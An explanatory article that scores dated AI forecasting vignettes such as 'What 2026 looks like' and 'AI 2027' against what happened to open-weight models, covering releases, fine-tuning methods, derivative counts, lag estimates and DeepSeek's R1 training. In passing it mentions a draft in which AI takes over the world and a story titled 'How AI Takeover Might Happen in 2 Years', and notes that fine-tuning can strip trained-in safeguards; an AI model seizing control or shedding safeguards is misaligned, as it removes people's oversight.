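# Open-weight models in dated AI scenarios, 2021 to 2025, scored against events

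## What is a dated AI vignette, and how can one be scored on open models?

A dated AI vignette is a story about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that ties its events to named years or months. An influential early example is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, published on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. It has one chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026 and describes chatbots, chip shortages and propaganda. Other writers then took up the form, and Kokotajlo returned to it with four co-authors in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Most of the years in these stories have now passed, so readers can compare the stories with what happened. One subject they can check is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

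### Open and closed models

The AI systems in these stories are neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until its output becomes useful. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that these numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

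*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website or programming interface. The developer can therefore refuse customers, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. It can still publish the weights later, but it then gives up these powers permanently because it cannot recall the copies.

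People often call open-weight models "open source", which is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licensing, requires in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The definition covers the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable frontier models come without the data and the training code. The loose usage is so common that *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a blog post of March 2025, corrects "open source" to "open weights" mid-sentence. A scenario's claim about "open-source models" therefore counts as a claim about open weights unless its author plainly means something stricter.

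Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what the model does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, for example. Fine-tuning an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's permission, and it can remove the safeguards that the developer trained in. A derivative model is one that somebody makes by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a published model, and then publishes. However, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Work of this kind has become more important. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

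The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. Because the frontier advances, open models can pass every fixed level of capability in a story and still trail the best closed models. So a forecast that open models will gain a certain ability needs a different test from a forecast that they will catch up.

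### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote his story for the Vignettes Workshop, which he and Katja Grace held online on 25 and 26 June 2021. According to the announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), participants would write plausible future histories, read one another's drafts, object to the implausible parts, then revise and repeat. One sample objection was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants did not need literary talent, and those who preferred to criticise did not have to write a story.

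The workshop was part of a wider effort by AI Impacts. Its page *AI Vignettes Project* (October 2021) mentions two small workshops and lists several purposes. One was to check that abstract views about AI, including predictions of human extinction, had at least one plausible concrete version. Another was to fill out the range of possible futures and so reduce bias in thinking about them. However, the writers had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection, so the number of vignettes with open models doesn't indicate how likely an open future is.

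The method of *What 2026 looks like* has only a few steps. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022. He then took that history as given, as though it had happened, and wrote 2023 as its continuation. With both years fixed he wrote 2024, and he went on in this way to 2026. In the notation of probability, where a vertical bar means "given", the chance of the whole story is

P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022, 2023) × …

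and each chapter is a guess about one factor. The chapters on 2023 and 2024 show the dependence. In the first, the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and look hard to scale up further. In the second, companies accordingly spend their money on fine-tuning the models they have. An error in an early chapter passes into the later ones.

He posted these five years to get comments and planned to continue to the end of the story, whatever that turned out to be. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he said that AI took over the world in his unfinished 2027 draft, and that he had found this part hard to write. Only the published chapters can fairly be scored.

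Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing his vignette. Writing down a concrete case sometimes teaches the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Serious discussion of AI's future was also mostly abstract, dealing with topics such as the growth of world output or the number of leading powers. Most storytellers arrange events to reach an ending they already know, whereas real events follow from earlier ones. He admired Paul Christiano's accounts of AI catastrophe but noted that they gave no dates or numbers, and he quoted Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted a story that stated world GDP in every year. Five years later, in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he called such stories a complement to ordinary forecasting. For example, he thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe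 themselves only when his story had reached that point.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure for *AI 2027*, with more people and more rounds. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but called the result one of many possible futures.

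### The texts

Six texts include enough dates to compare. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* recommends two of them, both short stories in which superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) arrives very soon: *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* by Gabriel Mukobi and *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* by Joshua Clymer. Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* covers a longer period. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a 165-page essay, according to *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026), a review of its predictions. Aschenbrenner argues for his forecasts in his own voice, so it is easier to hold him to them than to hold a fiction writer to the events of a plot.

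| Text | Author | Published | Years covered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | 6 August 2021 | 2022–2026 | Year-by-year vignette |
| *The next decades might be wild* | Marius Hobbhahn | 15 December 2022 | Several decades from 2022 | Future history |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Gabriel Mukobi | February 2024 | About one year | Short story |
| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | The decade from 2024 | Argumentative essay |
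| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Joshua Clymer | February 2025 | About two years | Short story |
| *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Scott Alexander | 3 April 2025 | Mid-2025 to 2027, then two endings | Vignette with research supplements |

Policy planners often write a set of scenarios instead of a single story. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five by varying whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. A set like that can include both one dominant actor and several competing ones. Someone writing a single story has to choose between them, and the choice may reflect only a slight preference.

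### Why a story is not a list of forecasts

An ordinary forecaster names an event, a date and a probability. After a hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether the events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. A vignette contains no probabilities. The writer may be nearly certain of one sentence and have made up the next because the plot needed a detail. Kokotajlo admitted that he made up many details this way.

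Length causes a further difficulty. Suppose that a story has twenty details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, and that the details are independent of one another. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.8 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

That is about 1%. The writer can expect sixteen of the details to come true, which would be a good record, but the story as a whole will almost certainly be false. Raising the probability of each detail to 95% raises the chance of a perfect story only to about 36%. One mistake in a vignette is therefore very weak evidence about the writer's judgement.

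In a real vignette the details are not independent, because the writer derived later events from earlier ones. If they tend to come true together, the chance of a perfect story rises above 1%, though it can't exceed 80%, the chance of any single detail. They also tend to fail together. One wrong assumption about the cost of training in 2023 might make six sentences about 2024 wrong, and a critic who counts these as six separate errors overstates how many misjudgements the writer made.

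*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions from the vignette's chapters on 2022 to 2024 and marks each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong (the post's own totals for the last two groups contain an addition error). The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. Accuracy should fall in roughly this way when each guess builds on earlier ones, but the grader spent about an hour on the marks and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

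Kokotajlo's own organisation, AI Futures Project, used another measure, pace, for the 2025 part of *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantities such as revenue and benchmark scores advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, but seven of those fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and the graders did not want one topic to count for so much. The score therefore depends on how the grader groups the predictions. Verdicts in words suit open models better than a single percentage would, because pace applies only to quantities that grow, and a company's decision to publish its weights is a yes-or-no event.

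### Kokotajlo's challenge

Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who later took that divergence as evidence against his judgement to produce a vignette they had written themselves in 2021. If it was about as detailed as his and more accurate, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect".

This challenge is a fair defence against hindsight. A critic who wrote nothing in 2021 made no predictions that could turn out wrong, and finding a mistake in 2026 takes far less skill than avoiding it in 2021. The challenge is also right to compare a vignette with other attempts at the same task. It is a good reason to excuse a reasonable number of wrong details and most errors of a year or two.

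The challenge to write a better vignette does not make a false statement true, however, and readers can record that an event failed to occur without writing a rival story. They can also criticise the reasoning that connects one event to the next, which they could have examined on the day of publication. Very few people wrote detailed vignettes in 2021, so the lack of a better one is weak evidence that Kokotajlo's was good. The defence is weaker still for *Situational Awareness*, which presents its main forecasts as conclusions of an argument. By 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors were inviting alternative scenarios, with thousands of dollars in prizes for the best, and they wrote that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right.

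### The scoring rules

A development in open models can be a stated claim, an implied claim or a silence, depending on how the text treats it. A stated claim is an explicit prediction that something will happen by a date. In *AI 2027*, for instance, the models that match an earlier product of the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, in early 2026 include an open-weight one. An implied claim is unwritten but necessary to the plot. Chinese spies in the same story plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, which would be pointless if OpenBrain had published them, so the plot requires the leading developer to keep its best models closed. A silence is a development that the text neither states nor implies. One can tell an implied claim from a silence by supposing the opposite and rereading the plot. The claim is implied if the plot no longer makes sense, and the text is silent if nothing changes.

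Each stated or implied claim gets one of four verdicts, based on evidence up to October 2026. Examples on topics other than open models show how the verdicts work.

- **Happened:** the event came in the period that the text gave for it. Kokotajlo put the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026, and both he and Collier count this as correct.
- **Happened at another time:** the event came earlier or later. *What 2026 looks like* has the chip battle between the United States and China in 2024, but it began in 2022.
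- **Did not happen:** the period has passed without the event. The shortage of chips was supposed to ease in 2024, and it grew worse.
- **Cannot yet be judged:** the period is still open, or the public evidence does not settle the matter. Everything that *AI 2027* places in 2027 belongs here.

A lenient grader can use the fourth verdict to avoid marking a prediction wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) guards against this by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It leaves four of its eight predictions open or too early to grade.

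An implied claim takes its date from the part of the story that depends on it. Graders are also more likely to make mistakes with implied claims, because two careful readers may disagree about what the plot requires. Even an explicit claim can be missed if it appears in an unexpected place. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* missed a prediction about vaccination campaigns in 2022 because Kokotajlo had put it in brackets in the chapter on 2024; a language model found it.

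When a vignette leaves out a development, the scorer records the omission but does not count it as a false prediction. Every vignette leaves out nearly everything that will happen, so penalizing omissions would give the shortest ones the worst scores. An omission can still be a flaw if the missing development would have changed the plot, but a critic has to show where the plot would have turned out differently.

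## What happened to open-weight models and the people who adapt them, 2021 to 2026?

When Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, anyone could download GPT-2 and GPT-J, but not GPT-3. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, until that November because it feared misuse. EleutherAI, an online volunteer group, released GPT-J in June 2021 with 6 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about thirty times as many as GPT-J. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, with a waiting list for new customers. People could alter GPT-3 only with the tools OpenAI offered.

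The main releases from outside China since then are these:

| Date | Model | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | Non-commercial; largest version on request only |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | Open download, some uses forbidden |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Open download, some uses forbidden |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Approved researchers only; leaked in March |
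| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Commercial use allowed, with restrictions |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | Unrestricted |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Commercial use allowed, with restrictions |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | Commercial use allowed, with restrictions |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Unrestricted |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | Unrestricted |
| By October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Open weights |
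| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Open weights |

### Large language models and small image models, 2022

Meta built OPT to match GPT-3 in size. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the one with 175 billion parameters, and only they could get it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, lists GPT-3's publication date as 28 May 2020 and OPT's as 2 May 2022, so outside researchers waited 23 months for weights of that size. BLOOM followed two months later with 176 billion parameters, and nobody had to apply for access. More than a thousand researchers had worked on it in BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, which also runs the website where most developers publish open models.

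Few individuals could run BLOOM. Its 176 billion parameters, at the usual two bytes each, take up about 350 gigabytes (GB), and the best home graphics cards of 2022 had 24 GB of memory. The largest open language models of that year were therefore useful mainly to universities and companies with their own servers.

Stable Diffusion reached a much wider public. It generates images from written descriptions and was small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. Within months hobbyists were training it on a few photographs of a person, or on one artist's drawings, and sharing the results. Its openness also made it easier to criticise. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told TIME in November 2024 that researchers had examined the training data of a later version, Stable Diffusion 2, for bias and copyright infringement. They could not do this with OpenAI's closed image generator, DALL-E.

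### The LLaMA leak

Language models reached hobbyists in 2023 through a leak. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained the small versions on far more text than usual for their size, and it reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. It offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy, and the files spread from there.

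Meta first tried to have the leaked copies of LLaMA taken down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Meta then released Llama 2 for open download on 18 July, less than five months after the leak. The leak ended any real chance of limiting LLaMA to approved researchers, but it may not have changed Meta's policy, because the company had already published most of the OPT family in 2022.

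Programmers soon made the leaked models easier to run. In March 2023 Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop. It used quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, here in four bits instead of sixteen. This shrank the smallest LLaMA to about 3.5 GB.

### Alpaca

LLaMA could continue a passage of text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March 2023 Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed them well. The method had three steps:

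1. The team took 175 sample tasks, each with an instruction and an answer written by people.
2. They showed these samples to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models, and had it write more of the same kind until they had 52,000. OpenAI charged them less than $500.
3. They trained LLaMA to give the answer when it received the instruction. This took three hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, at a cost of under $100.

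Five of the students then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

Alpaca showed that adapting a good model was cheap, but the total of under $600 leaves out the cost of building the models it depended on. Meta had reported about 82,000 processor-hours for training the smallest LLaMA, whereas the Stanford team needed 24 on the same kind of processor to adapt it. OpenAI had also paid to develop the model that wrote the answers.

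There was also some doubt about how much Alpaca had learned. Later in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the results, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT in areas the training examples did not cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. People who fine-tune models this way still depend on somebody else to publish a strong base model.

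### Low-rank adapters

Taori and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter and takes far more memory than running the model. A standard training program uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages that keep the changes steady. The smallest LLaMA has 6.74 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning needs about 108 GB, not counting working space.

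Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, in June 2021. A neural network holds most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. Hu and colleagues leave each original matrix W as it is and train a correction to it. They build the correction by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

new matrix = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as many of LLaMA's matrices do. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the size of W, but training only has to learn the entries of B and A. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before.

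With a rank of 8, the count for the smallest LLaMA is as follows:

- Changing one matrix directly means training 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- Training B and A instead means 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.
- The model has 32 layers, and a common recipe adapts two matrices in each. That makes 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 trained parameters.
- This is about 0.06% of the model's 6.74 billion parameters.

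The fixed weights take about 13.5 GB at two bytes each. The trained part needs only about 67 megabytes (MB), even at 16 bytes per parameter, so the whole job, including some working space, fits on a 24 GB gaming card. Within days of Alpaca's release, the programmer Eric Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, which reproduced the Stanford recipe on one such card in a few hours.

At two bytes per parameter, the finished adapter takes up about 8 MB, so a hobbyist can publish it without uploading the whole model. Many adapters can share one copy of the base model. Anyone who prefers a single file can add B × A to W permanently.

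LoRA works when a low-rank update can express the change a task requires. Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that on programming and mathematics, LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning, but the model kept more of its other skills. That tradeoff suits a change of tone or format, but is less suitable for teaching a model a large new subject.

The computer must still hold the fixed weights in memory. In May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory this takes with QLoRA, which combines adapters with four-bit storage. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a single 48 GB card. But a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 GB even at four bits. The warning from Tse and colleagues about the cost of adapting the largest open models therefore still holds, and hobbyists mostly adapt smaller ones.

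### From Llama 2 to gpt-oss

LLaMA's licence had ruled out commercial use, and businesses could not safely build on leaked files. Llama 2's licence permitted commercial products, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

Mistral AI, a French start-up, published Mistral 7B ten weeks later without such conditions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, Mistral 7B has 111 points and the largest Llama 2 has 113. The margins of error overlap, so the two are roughly level on this measure, although the Llama model has ten times as many parameters. Such improvements helped hobbyists most, because better models now fitted on the computers they already owned.

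Meta did the opposite in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Epoch estimates that training that version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. In an open letter quoted by TIME, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not his company's business. He expected later Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry.

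That did not happen. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Epoch scored its Maverick version at 133.5 in the October 2025 edition of the index. OpenAI's o1, which was already four months old when Llama 4 came out, scored 140.6. In early 2026 the newsletter Interconnects wrote that all the open models people had discussed over the previous year came from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always been Llamas.

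On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* describes their reasoning as close to that of OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Epoch's later scores are less favorable to gpt-oss, with 141 for the larger model and 147 for o4-mini, although the margins again overlap. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a clearly better closed model that scores 150.

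Google had followed a similar policy for longer. It published its small Gemma models in 2024, 2025 and April 2026, and sold access to its larger Gemini models. Mistral's record is also mixed. Epoch lists Mistral Large 2 as open for non-commercial use only, and Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, as closed. Until 2025, Meta was the main Western company that regularly published the weights of its best language model.

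### Meta's turn

Meta gave up its practice of releasing open weights on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark was much closer to the frontier than Llama 4 had been. Epoch gives it 155 points, against 157 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released twelve days after Muse Spark, has 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the strongest open model that spring would probably have been American.

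In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On 12 October it presented Wonder and Wonder Full, closed models that it compared with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and long autonomous tasks. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief of AI, called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Because Wang works for Meta, independent tests are needed to confirm this. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers together can run the model.

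TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Meta, which used to publish its best models, had thus adopted roughly the same policy as OpenAI and Google.

Other Western developers moved toward open models in the same period. By October Mistral had released Large 4, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that TechCentral.ie presents as a challenge to the Chinese lead. Reflection AI, an American start-up, had raised $2 billion in October 2025 on a promise to build open frontier models. In 2026 Reflection and the chip company Nvidia released open models for companies to run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.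 The consulting firm EY and the finance company Ramp were already tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This omission matters more to people who want to check what a model learned from or rebuild it than to people who want to adapt it, because LoRA needs only the weights.

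### Counting the derivative models

Hugging Face keeps a public record of every model shared there, so researchers can measure how much adaptation takes place. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million of these models and traces which ones were made from others. It includes four kinds of derivative: fine-tuned models, adapters, quantized copies, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. One language model from IBM's Granite series has 146 descendants, many by independent developers.

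In autumn 2026 Hugging Face reported more than three million public models on its site, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page. That suggests the number grew by about half in little more than a year, although the researchers and the company may have counted slightly differently. Both totals include models for images, speech and other purposes. The Centre for Future Generations counts more than 200,000 models that generate text.

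Very few of these models have many users. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models, or about 0.035%, receiving 80% of them. The researchers identified fine-tuned models by their names and labels, and they warn that they may have missed some because uploaders label their work inconsistently. Missing entries could change the exact shares but are unlikely to change the general pattern.

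Many people publish adaptations, but they start from a few base models, and most adaptations attract little attention. The companies that release popular base models have great influence over the people who adapt them. Meta's decision to stop releasing its best model affected far more people than just its customers.

Some developers also build on one another's adaptations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. In a typical chain, one person might fine-tune a company's base model for conversation, and another might then compress the result for laptops.

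Download figures are only a rough guide to use, because a company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single download may serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face also gives only a running total for each model, so growth in downloads is harder to track than growth in the number of models. Other evidence suggests that adaptation matters beyond hobbyists. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that the AI in India's public services was built almost entirely on open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the numbers of open-weight models and of organisations making them had grown faster since 2023 than those of their closed equivalents.

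### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025 it compared the best open and the best closed ECI scores from January 2023 onward. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch measured how many months later the open models got there. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's headline gives the average as about three months.

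Epoch calculated the lag differently in its May 2026 update. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and counted the time since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This lag averaged four months, and the open models were 8 points behind on the index. The two figures are poor evidence that the lag grew, although Epoch calls the new one slightly larger. Four months lies well inside the earlier interval, and the earlier study averaged over scores rather than days.

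Both studies use a lenient test for when an open model has caught up. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times in the 2026 study, using random samples of the test results. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

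### Why the earlier estimate was a year

In November 2024 Epoch had found that the best open model equalled the closed ones "but with a lag of about one year", as Ben Cottier, who led the study, told TIME. The study compared hundreds of models released since 2018, using separate tests and the computing power used to train them. Centre for Future Generations reports that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The ECI instead combines many tests, so a long lag on one task affects the result less.

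The measured lag also depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. In TIME's example, the largest Llama 3.1 took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, from March 2023 to July 2024. But on the ECI, the same Llama also tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and only a month old. Epoch notes that this tie lasted until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The lag is therefore 16 months if it measures how long GPT-4's level of ability stayed closed, or one month if it measures the age of the newest closed model that Llama could match.

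The old and new studies give nearly the same lag for GPT-4 itself. In the October 2025 calculation, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was the first open model to catch up with GPT-4, after about 14 months. The average lag over the whole period is far shorter because open developers matched other capability levels much sooner. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, and it made up much of the record researchers had in 2024.

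Later releases shortened the average further. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, also finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. But it goes on to describe the next advance, the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived four months later, too late for Cottier's study.

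### Other measures

Estimates from 2026 of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the skill researchers test. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. From METR's data, Mozilla calculated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If the best open model could complete seven-hour tasks half the time, the best closed model could do the same with tasks of about twelve hours.

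The lag is longer in some specialised areas. In two Epoch AI comparisons from autumn 2026, listed in *Open-weight models*, open models were about 7 months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024, reported by TIME | Separate tests and training compute | About a year |
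| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The shorter estimates are probably too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Epoch cites evidence that open models fall further behind closed ones when the questions are private, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The paper also cautions that private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and the hosting can be faulty. Epoch also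 points out that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so the public record may miss the frontier. For 2026, a lag of four to seven months fits most of these results, though the lag may be longer on private tests.

When the best closed models improve quickly, open models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the level the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

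Hobbyists wait even longer for frontier performance, because the strongest open models are too large for their computers. In August 2025, Epoch found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

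## How did Chinese laboratories come to publish the strongest open weights?

Chinese companies joined the field in 2023, when Meta still led it. Alibaba, an online retailer that also sells cloud computing, released Qwen-7B in August, about two weeks after Llama 2, and a 72-billion-parameter version in November. The same week, DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published a 67-billion-parameter model whose design largely followed Llama's.

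Alibaba went on to offer models in many sizes. Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, came in seven, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, so a developer could pick one for a phone or a server. DeepSeek worked on making large models cheaper. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token, the word fragment a model reads or writes. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network consists of small sub-networks, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but the computer must still hold every parameter in memory.

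DeepSeek-V3 followed on 26 December 2024, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.788 million processor-hours on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules. At $2 an hour, this comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

V3 was still well behind the frontier. By yaroslavvb's measure, it matched Claude 3 Opus after a lag of 9.8 months, the widest in his record. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two analyses use different tests, but R1 probably explains much of the difference. V3 answered questions directly, whereas R1 could first work through a problem at length, as OpenAI's o1 models did.

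### What DeepSeek published with R1

OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper describing its method, which starts from V3 and trains it by trial and error:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually in mathematics or programming.
2. A simple program checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
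3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Older versions of this training needed a second large network to estimate how good each answer was. DeepSeek's method replaces that network with the group average, which saves memory and computation.

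DeepSeek first applied the method without showing the model any worked solutions. This version, R1-Zero, improved from solving 15.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt to solving 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and further rounds of training later. The paper also describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried without success.

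DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the competition problems. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly by trial and error. A laboratory with little computing power could therefore do better by training a small model on a strong model's reasoning than by repeating the whole method on the small model.

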